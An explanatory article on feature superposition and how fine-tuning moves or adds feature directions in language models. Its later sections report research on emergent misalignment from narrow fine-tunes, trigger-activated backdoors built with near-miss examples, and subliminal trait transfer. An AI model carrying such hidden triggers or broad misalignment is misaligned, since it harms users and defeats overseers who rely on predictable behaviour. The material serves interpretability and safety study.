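# Feature geometry in superposition: how fine-tuning makes room for new behaviours and moves existing features

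## How can a model hold more features than it has dimensions?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It turns each word or word fragment into a list of a few thousand numbers, which its layers rewrite step by step to produce a prediction. Those numbers represent what the network has computed about the text so far, such as that it is French, that it is computer code, or that it mentions a dog. There are probably far more of these properties than there are numbers in the list. The leading explanation of how they all fit is superposition, in which each property gets a direction in the space of possible lists, and the directions overlap.

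The arrangement of features matters when developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. If overlapping directions already fill the space, a new behaviour might get its own direction or reuse old ones, and either could disturb neighbouring features. Fine-tuning can also introduce behaviour that nobody asked for, and knowing where new behaviours end up could help people find it. People sometimes describe fine-tuning as "carving out" new regions inside a model. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires some vocabulary and geometry.

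### Activations, features and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. If the list has m numbers, the activation is a point in m-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keep a running activation, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result back in. A late layer can therefore use a property that an early layer detected, and everything the layers pass on has to share the same m dimensions.

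A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents each feature as a fixed direction, and the activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that representing features as directions is natural for a network because most of its arithmetic is linear.

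The hypothesis has survived at least one apparent counterexample. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe, but not with a linear map. In a comment published with the toy-models paper, Neel Nanda explains that the network represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's", while the researchers had looked for black and white. The linear map worked once the labels were changed.

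Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Networks also use dot products to read features. For example, a later layer can measure how strongly "French" is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the French direction. If every other feature direction is at right angles to that one, the other features don't affect the result. If the direction for "Canada" has a cosine of 0.2 with it, any text about Canada registers as slightly French, a false signal called interference. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

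### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues, working at Anthropic and Harvard, answered this with about the smallest network that shows the effect. Its input x is a vector of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means sparse features, ones that are rarely present. A matrix W squeezes the n values into a hidden vector with only m entries:

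h = Wx, with m smaller than n

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and its length is the strength of the encoding. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h, using the same matrix transposed, a bias b, and a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a weight on each feature for its importance. Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

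x′ᵢ = ReLU( (wᵢ·wᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ), summing over every other feature j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If a feature is absent and the interference is negative, the ReLU alone removes it. If the interference is slightly positive, a negative bias can push it below zero, but the bias also shrinks the true signal a little.

Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features. The same is true with the ReLU when features are dense (present nearly all the time). But as Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, ReLU networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions began to store more than 5 features, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

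Why sparsity helps is easiest to see in a case with two features and one dimension, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the first is stored as +1 and the second as −1, a positive hidden value means that the first is on and a negative value means that the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero and the network recovers neither. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and ignoring the second gives an error of p instead. For features present one time in a hundred, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 rather than 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. For features present half the time, the two errors are equal.

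The ReLU matters here because, as Shi and colleagues show, a purely linear reader can never explain more than half of the variance of either feature in this code, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear predictor trained on activations) therefore does not by itself show that the model fails to represent a property.

### Three features in a plane

Now take three features and two dimensions. Let the three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

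w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the input's representation with that feature's vector, then applying a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, the dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly. If features 1 and 2 are present together at equal strength, each is read at half its true value. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and the result is identical to that of an empty input. When the features are independent and each is present in one percent of inputs, about one percent of the inputs that contain any of the three contain more than one.

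How much of the plane does each feature get? Capacity puts a number on it:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. The value is 1 when a feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and it falls towards 0 as other directions crowd in. In the triangle the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature has capacity 2/3 and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions. This is no accident. Scherlis and colleagues, who introduced the name, proved that the capacities can never add up to more than m, whatever the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity feature dimensionality.

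The features' capacities can add up to at most the number of dimensions, so if a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds 100,000 features, their average capacity is at most about 0.04. The Welch bound, a standard lower bound on overlap, requires only that the most similar pair among 100,000 unit-length directions in this layer have a cosine of at least about 0.015 in absolute value. But small overlaps add up when several features are active together. Shi and colleagues stress that many nearly perpendicular directions can fit in a space and still be hard to read in that case. A single linear map that has to read every combination of k active features accurately needs a width that grows roughly with the square of k. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can manage with a width roughly proportional to k, if the directions are suitable.

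When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra) and 2/5 (pentagons), along with some rarer shapes. They suspected that this was partly specific to the toy model. That seems right, because Scherlis and colleagues used a different training objective and got large shared blocks in cases where the ReLU network forms small polygons. Unlike these shapes, the limit on total capacity applies to any set of directions, because it follows from algebra.

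### Why features that occur together lie close together

Real features don't occur independently of one another. "Christmas", for example, appears with "December" far more often than with "August". The discussion so far has treated overlap as something to minimise, which is correct for independent features but not necessarily for correlated ones.

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, features that occur together are generally at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, they lie as close together as possible, and with even less room they merge into one direction that represents both. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference.

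A larger experiment explains why it helps for correlated features to have similar directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia, so the experimenters knew every true feature and kept all the natural correlations. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have a positive dot product, the interference term in the reconstruction raises the reading for "Christmas" when "December" is present. That change is usually correct because the two words tend to occur together, so the interference is useful evidence. When "December" occurs without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false reading.

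The network relied almost entirely on surrounding words to recover some words. It could barely recover "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when they were presented alone, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, which mirrors how often each pair of months appears together. Prieto and colleagues also found that related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions for the vocabulary. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours solutions that use correlations because they need a total squared weight of only about m, the number of dimensions, while giving each of d features a full-length direction needs about d.

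### Estimating features in a real model

In the toy model, the feature directions can be read from the columns of W. Language models come with no such list of features or directions, and the standard tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. It takes an activation h, computes a much longer list of coefficients z = ReLU(Uh + b), most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, ĥ = Dz. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain version, in which training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. A latent's column in D estimates a feature's direction, and its coefficient estimates how strongly that feature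 is present. A crosscoder is a variant trained on two models at once. Dictionaries for OpenAI's GPT-4 have had up to 16 million latents.

SAEs also allow a rough measure of how crowded a network's features are. Bereska and colleagues compute the entropy of each latent's share of the total activation, convert it into an effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most one effective feature per neuron even when compressed, so they did without superposition, probably because their inputs are not sparse.

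### How well the picture holds up

One objection is that some features are not single directions. Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week and the months as two-dimensional circles. In two of the models, replacing only the circular part of an activation with that of another day or month had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, so the models do use the circle. But the Wikipedia experiment shows that a circle can also come from twelve one-dimensional features packed together according to their correlations.

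Prieto and colleagues propose telling the cases apart by asking whether the shape follows from correlations in the data. They trained a network to predict the relative positions of American cities, with each pair of cities appearing only once so that correlations could not shape the result. The network's embedding still formed a map. Accuracy was 93 percent when they kept only the part of the embedding that encodes the coordinates, and 22 percent when they removed that part. Here the network stores a quantity, and the geometry is part of the calculation. Shi and colleagues treat the days and months as still contested, and add a counting task in which a language model manipulates a curved shape that SAE latents can only represent in pieces. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

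Related concepts cluster, and the months are arranged in order. Crowding alone doesn't explain this, because if only the total interference on a feature mattered, its neighbours would be arbitrary. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because their relationship matters. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace and those of a coin share another, at right angles to the first. A method that returns five separate vectors loses this grouping. Within the superposition picture, correlation explains much of this structure, though the best evidence comes from word checklists rather than a language model. A cosine of 0.3 between two features could therefore be an accident of packing, a trace of co-occurrence or something the model computes with, and we can't tell which from the cosine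 alone.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still get the features wrong, and Shi and colleagues collect many examples. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word activated instead. In one synthetic test with known features, SAEs explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions, although recovery was almost complete in another test. Dictionaries whose directions were frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on three standard metrics. These results show problems with SAEs as a measurement tool and don't refute superposition, but they do mean that a change in a latent is not necessarily a change in a feature.

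In the literature that Shi and colleagues cover, no one has listed a trained network's features and shown that one layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions. They consider it an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. Treating it as a useful description is enough for reasoning about overlap and budgets, but relying on the exact angle between any two latents would be rash.

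### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples. It adjusts the weights, the numbers in the matrices that turn one activation into the next, but does not change the number of dimensions. It moves feature directions only indirectly, by changing the weights that write and read them. Displacement is any change in an existing feature's direction or strength that comes from learning something new.

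Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer by leaving each original matrix M fixed and adding BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with M + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains about 65,000 weights instead of nearly 17 million. For any input, the added output is a combination of the 8 columns of B, so LoRA can write along at most 8 independent directions at that point in the network. These can be any directions, including blends of existing features, and later layers can turn a small change into large and varied effects.

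Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as code with security holes. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular kind of input, called the trigger.

### Directions and regions

Talk of "new regions" easily confuses feature directions with regions. A feature direction is a vector that the model can add to its activations, in varying amounts, on any input. A region is a set of inputs, together with the activations they produce. A fine-tuned model's newly learned region is the set of inputs on which it computes something the original model did not.

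Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in French whenever a prompt mentions chess. The model already had a direction for chess and one for French. The new region is the set of prompts that mention chess, but fine-tuning may have only linked the two existing directions without adding a new one.

The triangle gives an exact example. Suppose each of the three features is either 0 or 1, and training adds an output that should fire only when features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent. On such inputs, h = w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. An output that takes the dot product of h with −w₃ gets 1 on these inputs, 1/2 when either feature 1 or feature 2 is present alone, and zero or less on every other input. With a threshold of 3/4, it fires only when it should. The new behaviour has its own region, although no column of W has moved. Comparing the feature directions before and after training would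 therefore miss the new behaviour, but testing the model with features 1 and 2 present together would reveal it.

The reverse can also happen. A fine-tuned model might write an entirely new direction into the residual stream on every input. If that changes what the model computes on every input, the new region is the whole input space rather than a part of it.

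## How much of the feature space does a new behaviour need?

In the triangle, the new behaviour needed no new direction. Language models are harder to check in this way, so it helps to break a behaviour into parts and ask how much of the feature space each part needs.

### The parts of a conditional behaviour

The model from the earlier example, which answers in French whenever a prompt mentions chess, has to recognise chess, stay in English when the prompt is about draughts, and write into the residual stream whatever makes later layers produce French. The requirements below come from analysing the geometry, not from measurements.

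Recognising chess takes no extra room if the model already has a chess direction, because the weights that read a direction don't occupy space in the activations. The same is true of many combinations of existing features, as in the triangle. But if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, its pieces sit at different positions in the text, so one layer has to combine them and pass on to a later layer the information that the whole string is present. Carrying that information takes a direction, either a new one or one already in use.

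A prompt about draughts is a near-miss prompt, one that resembles the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. Suppose the draughts direction d has a cosine of 0.4 with the chess direction c, and both have length 1. A reader that simply uses c gets 0.4 from draughts. A threshold above 0.4 would fix that, and so would a tilted reader:

r = (c − 0.4d) / (1 − 0.4²)

This reader outputs exactly 1 for c and exactly 0 for d. It adds no direction to the activations, but it is 9 percent longer than c. If the cosine between c and d were 0.9, it would be 2.3 times as long. A longer reader also picks up more interference from everything else. Excluding near-misses therefore requires larger weights and adds noise, and both increase steeply as the near-misses get closer.

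A model that can already write French needs no new direction to produce French output. It needs one only if its later layers have no suitable direction to act on, and those layers must then also learn to use the new one.

People who deliberately build backdoors include near-misses in the training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), about 5 percent of the backdoor training examples contained the trigger, and an equal share were near-misses with ordinary helpful answers.

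A model can learn to recognise a trigger almost entirely with features it already has. In one experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) got Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, without changing any weights. They learned a single fixed vector and added it at the last position of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present. The model chose correctly on nearly all unseen examples of the same kind. They tentatively explain this through attention, in which each position in a text uses a search vector to fetch information from other positions. The added vector changes the last position's search vector so that it matches something already present in the trigger's tokens, and the information fetched from them pushes the model towards risk. When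 they restored the original search vectors in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a related finding by Lasnier and colleagues, who studied backdoors that switch the output language. The attention heads that respond to the trigger overlap substantially with the heads that normally encode which language to write in. Recognising a trigger can take more room in other cases. In image models, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a single direction modulates the backdoor behaviour, but recognising a trigger spread over the whole picture takes different features in different patches, and so more directions than the behaviour itself.

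### One adapter, one direction

The smallest possible LoRA adapter has rank 1. It adds the product of two vectors, baᵀ, to a weight matrix, so for an input x the output changes by

(a·x) b

The change at that point always lies along the vector b, and its amount depends on the input's dot product with the vector a.

Ed and Anna, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, placed one such adapter in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen-14B. They attached it to the matrix that writes the output of the layer's MLP, the block that processes each position separately, to the residual stream. In each run, they trained the adapter on harmful advice from one narrow field, then asked the model open questions about other topics. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time after training on extreme-sports advice, 16 percent after medical advice and 21.5 percent after financial advice. More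 than 99.5 percent of answers were coherent. So an adapter that writes a single direction in one layer was enough to change behaviour on many topics.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced misalignment with a rank-1 adapter but found related results fragile. After training on good financial advice, their model seemed harder to misalign again, but this effect disappeared once they gave the good and bad answers similar lengths. Sudden turns in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not reliably track behaviour. The rank-1 result still holds, but these findings are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

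To find a direction for misalignment in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Ed and Anna averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. When they added this direction to the original chat model's activations at one middle layer, up to 50 percent of its answers were misaligned.

They also tried removing such a direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. In a model with nine rank-1 adapters, misalignment fell from 11.25 percent to zero when they removed each layer's own direction, and to 1 percent when they removed layer 24's direction from all layers. Removing the same direction from a model fine-tuned on different data (extreme-sports advice), with 336 rank-32 adapters, reduced misalignment from 20.2 to 4.5 percent. That model's adapters could have written along thousands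 of directions, but most of its misalignment depended on one that came from a much smaller fine-tune.

More than one direction can misalign the model. Ed and Anna trained a single rank-1 adapter whose vector b also misaligns it, but b had a cosine of only 0.04 with the averaged direction at the same layer. Two random directions in 5,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the two vectors are nearly unrelated. They do share a component that contributes to misalignment, since removing the averaged direction from b cut misalignment by 30 percent. The changes they cause in later layers reach a cosine of 0.42, apparently because those layers turn different inputs into similar results. On other tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly found that retraining a vector from a different random start gave one with a low cosine to the first. *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports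 that adapters in a single layer can cause the misalignment, but that fixed vectors extracted from them reproduce it only partly.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports convergence in the weights as well. If we treat all the weight changes from each fine-tune as one long vector, the vectors from different narrow harmful tasks have high cosine similarities and share a lower-dimensional subspace. Models made by blending two of these fine-tunes stay harmful. This suggests that training on different tasks leads to the same small family of weight changes. It does not show how many feature directions those changes affect, because a direction in weight space describes a change in how the model computes activations and is not itself a feature.

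These small adapters are partly conditional, but their effects can also appear in unrelated contexts. Ed and Anna tested this on the nine-adapter model, using the nine amounts a·x as input to a simple classifier. It told bad medical answers from good ones with 69 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two of the adapters seemed to specialise in medicine and six in general misalignment. Turning up only the six made 52 percent of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. When the researchers turned up the medical pair and turned the other six negative, 30 percent of answers discussed medicine, though none of the questions did.

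A sharp filter is possible but less efficient. In *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, the same researchers kept bad advice confined to medicine by penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects. The narrow solutions usually needed larger weights than the general ones and still fitted the training data less well. When the researchers dropped the penalty and kept training, the models became generally misaligned. A tilted reader would lead us to expect larger weights, but one of the narrow solutions was a constant vector, which has no reader. In that case, the model's own circuits must have determined when the bad advice appeared.

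### Counting what an adapter adds

The single-direction experiments all concern traits that a model can probably already represent. K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked at ordinary instruction training instead, with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B. K ran the same texts through the model with and without each adapter and subtracted:

h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base

K then trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents on these differences, for each rank at six of the model's 42 layers.

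The paper equates h_Δ with BAx, the output of one adapter. This is correct for a single matrix that receives the same input in both models. But a difference measured after layer 38 also includes the effects of the adapters in all earlier layers, and the changes those adapters cause in the original layers' outputs. A rank-4 adapter therefore doesn't limit the difference to four dimensions.

At layer 38, the average token had about 30 active latents at rank 4 and 42 at rank 32. At layer 5, it had 10 and 12. Raising the rank eightfold therefore increased the number of active latents by at most 38 percent in these cases, while moving from layer 5 to layer 38 roughly tripled it. The size of the difference grew about eighteenfold from layer 5 to layer 38 and barely depended on rank.

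K concludes that the adapters' features are largely separate from the base model's, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For each learned direction, K found the closest match in a published dictionary for the base model, and the median cosine was about 0.066. K compares this with zero, the expected cosine for a random pair of directions, even though each match was the best of 16,384 candidates. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would also have a median cosine of about 0.066. The learned directions could be new features, or they could be directions that training hardly moved from their random starting values.

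The base dictionary also failed to reconstruct the differences, with errors larger than the differences themselves. But such a dictionary can only add features in positive amounts, so it can't represent the negative difference left when an adapter weakens an existing feature. Crosscoders, which are trained on both models at once, are better suited to deciding whether a latent is new. K used one random seed and had no second base-model SAE for comparison. Its adapted models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so the counts describe how a disturbance spreads through the network, without a visible change in behaviour.

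### What LoRA rank does and doesn't measure

Rank, which the trainer chooses, can be a misleading measure of how much room a new behaviour needs, as experiments on subliminal learning show. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue number sequences. They discard everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student on them, and the student starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

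Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this at many ranks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. Where a trait transferred, the effect was weak at low rank, rose to a peak and then fell, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles.

An eagle preference almost certainly doesn't need eight times as much room as a cat preference. At ranks below 64, the adapter's first singular vector, its single strongest pair of reading and writing directions, recovered most of the effect for every animal tested. The best rank also changed with the prompt. For wolves, it was 32 when the researchers trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), and 8 when they did both with ChatGPT's. The best rank partly reflects which solution training finds. At very low ranks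 the student doesn't pick up the signal, and at high ranks it seems to match the numbers without learning the trait. Nief and colleagues leave open why this happens.

Fine-tuning on insecure code gives partly similar results. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on such code and found that 10.4 percent of answers were broadly misaligned at adapter rank 1, 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. The cosine between the shift in activations and an existing misalignment direction also fell, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning, the cosine was −0.10 and misalignment was close to zero. They suggest that a low-rank adapter is too constrained to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens an existing persona that would write such code.

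That is plausible for this case, but it doesn't generalise well. The 7B and 14B versions of the model showed no peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of the 32B model's answers misaligned. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tried 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. Misalignment peaked near rank 50 and was low at the lowest ranks. Cundy warns that the overall rate was only about 2 percent and that two questions produced most of the effect.

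Performance on the training task itself improved more predictably with rank. Cundy's models got steadily better at predicting insecure code, and K's adapters fitted their instruction data better with each increase. A broad trait that the model already represents may need only one written direction, while a detailed skill continues to benefit from more.

### Why a small change can reach far

Superposition is one reason a low-rank change can alter many features. If an adapter adds a vector δ to an activation, the reading of every feature i changes by wᵢ·δ, where wᵢ is the direction used to read that feature. If there are 100,000 feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, with no special alignment among them, δ can be at right angles to at most 4,095 of them. Its overlap with a random direction is typically about 1/64, so a δ of length 1 shifts most readings by one or two hundredths and a few closely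 related ones by much more. Most of the small shifts have no effect because the reading stays below a threshold, but some push a reading across it.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that activations before and after fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity, yet the SAE latents computed from them diverged significantly. Some of that divergence may come from the SAE's sensitivity to small changes. Later layers spread the change further, because they apply nonlinear functions to the altered activation and attention carries the results to other positions.

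Even a rank-1 adapter changes the activation at least slightly on practically every input, because the amount a·x is zero only when x is exactly at right angles to a. Wang and colleagues gave a single-layer adapter 64 directions to write along, then compared what it added on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks the added vectors lay along nearly the same line. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found moderate to high overlap between the subspaces in which narrow fine-tuning shifts activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.

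A high-rank change can also have a tiny region. For example, a detector for one password could switch on a change along fifty directions. In the subliminal experiments, a name in the prompt largely determined where the change applied. At rank 32, the student trained on wolf data mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with Qwen's default system prompt, and in 13 percent with an empty one. For cats and eagles, switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching them on everywhere else recovered very little.

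## Does fine-tuning create new features or reuse existing ones?

Fine-tuning may write a direction that the original model already used, or one that it never had. To tell which, researchers have to match features across the two models without a list of features for either. They have several methods for this, and each tends to be biased in a different way, which partly explains why researchers disagree about the answer.

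### Matching features across two models

Matching latents between two separately trained SAEs is unreliable because even SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. The simplest alternative is to train one SAE on the base model, freeze it and apply it to both the base and fine-tuned models. Any change in the latents then comes from the model rather than the dictionary.

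Using a frozen dictionary, Chopra found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on logical inference changed the latents much more than the activations. At layer 22 of 26, the average cosine between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for the activations and 0.56 for the latents. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by about 28 percent of that length, and because each latent has a threshold, a shift of this size can switch many latents on or off. A frozen dictionary can detect a change but can describe it only in terms of the old latents.

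Retraining the dictionary removes that limit. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training a base model's SAE along two paths. One path introduces the fine-tuning data first and then the fine-tuned model, while the other reverses the order. Both paths start from the same dictionary, so latent 500 on one corresponds to latent 500 on the other. The researchers then measure how far each latent's direction turns in the second step of each path. If it turns a long way in both, neither the new data nor the new model alone explains the change.

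A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single coefficient for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ·h_base + qⱼ·h_ft + bⱼ)

It then rebuilds each model's activation from the same coefficients, using a separate set of directions for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ uⱼ + c_base

ĥ_ft = Σ fⱼ vⱼ + c_ft

Here p and q are reading directions, b and c are biases, uⱼ is the latent's direction in the base model and vⱼ is its direction in the fine-tuned one. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, uⱼ should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the two lengths:

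Rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)]

The measure is 1 when the latent exists only in the fine-tuned model, 0 when it exists only in the base model, and ½ when the two lengths are equal. The usual labels are "fine-tuned-only" (or "chat-only") from 0.9 up, "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" up to 0.1. The measure ignores the angle between uⱼ and vⱼ, so a latent whose two directions have the same length counts as shared even if they are at right angles.

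### How a sparsity penalty makes old features look new

The first crosscoders kept most coefficients at zero with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖) to the training loss for every latent. They produced thousands of latents that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty creates many of these latents.

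A crosscoder can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when it is only weaker in the base model, a fault called complete shrinkage. In a simplified case, a feature has strength s, the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength t, and training minimises ½(s − t)² + 0.2t. The best t is s − 0.2, or zero if s is below 0.2. A feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model is therefore reconstructed with strength 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model.

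The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a base-only and a chat-only latent that always activate together, so training doesn't favour the shared latent. BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, keeps only the largest coefficients across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. It puts no direct pressure on the lengths of the latents' vectors, and a pair of latents uses two of the kept coefficients where a shared latent would use one.

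Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly new latent is also present in the base model. They find the multiple of fⱼvⱼ that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To identify which fault made a latent wrongly look new, they compute the ratio separately on what the crosscoder reconstructs and on what it misses.

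They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only latents, and 2,132 of them were false, with a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK version had 134, of which one was false. The pattern held for other models:

| Models compared | Fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | Of these, false | Fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
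|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The 134 surviving latents are the best evidence that chat training adds new features. Many have clear meanings. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, and others activate when the user states something false, asks about the model's feelings or requests a summary. About 40 percent activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which rarely appear in base models' training data.

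Minder and colleagues also tested whether such latents matter for behaviour by adding latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measuring how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens tested, the top half of these closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. Using every latent closed 78 percent. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the chat behaviour as the part it captured.

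Even a surviving latent may not be a new direction. Among the L1 latents, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents activated mostly on different texts. In some of these, the chat model seems to use an existing direction in new contexts. They acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this reuse from a direction that training created.

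BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Removing this bias produced more chat-only latents, but also more false ones. The zeros for medical and reasoning training could therefore mean that no new features appeared, or that the new features were too small for BatchTopK to select.

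### The case for reuse

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat data raised unexplained variance by about 5 percent even in the base model. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2 to 3 percent. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones.

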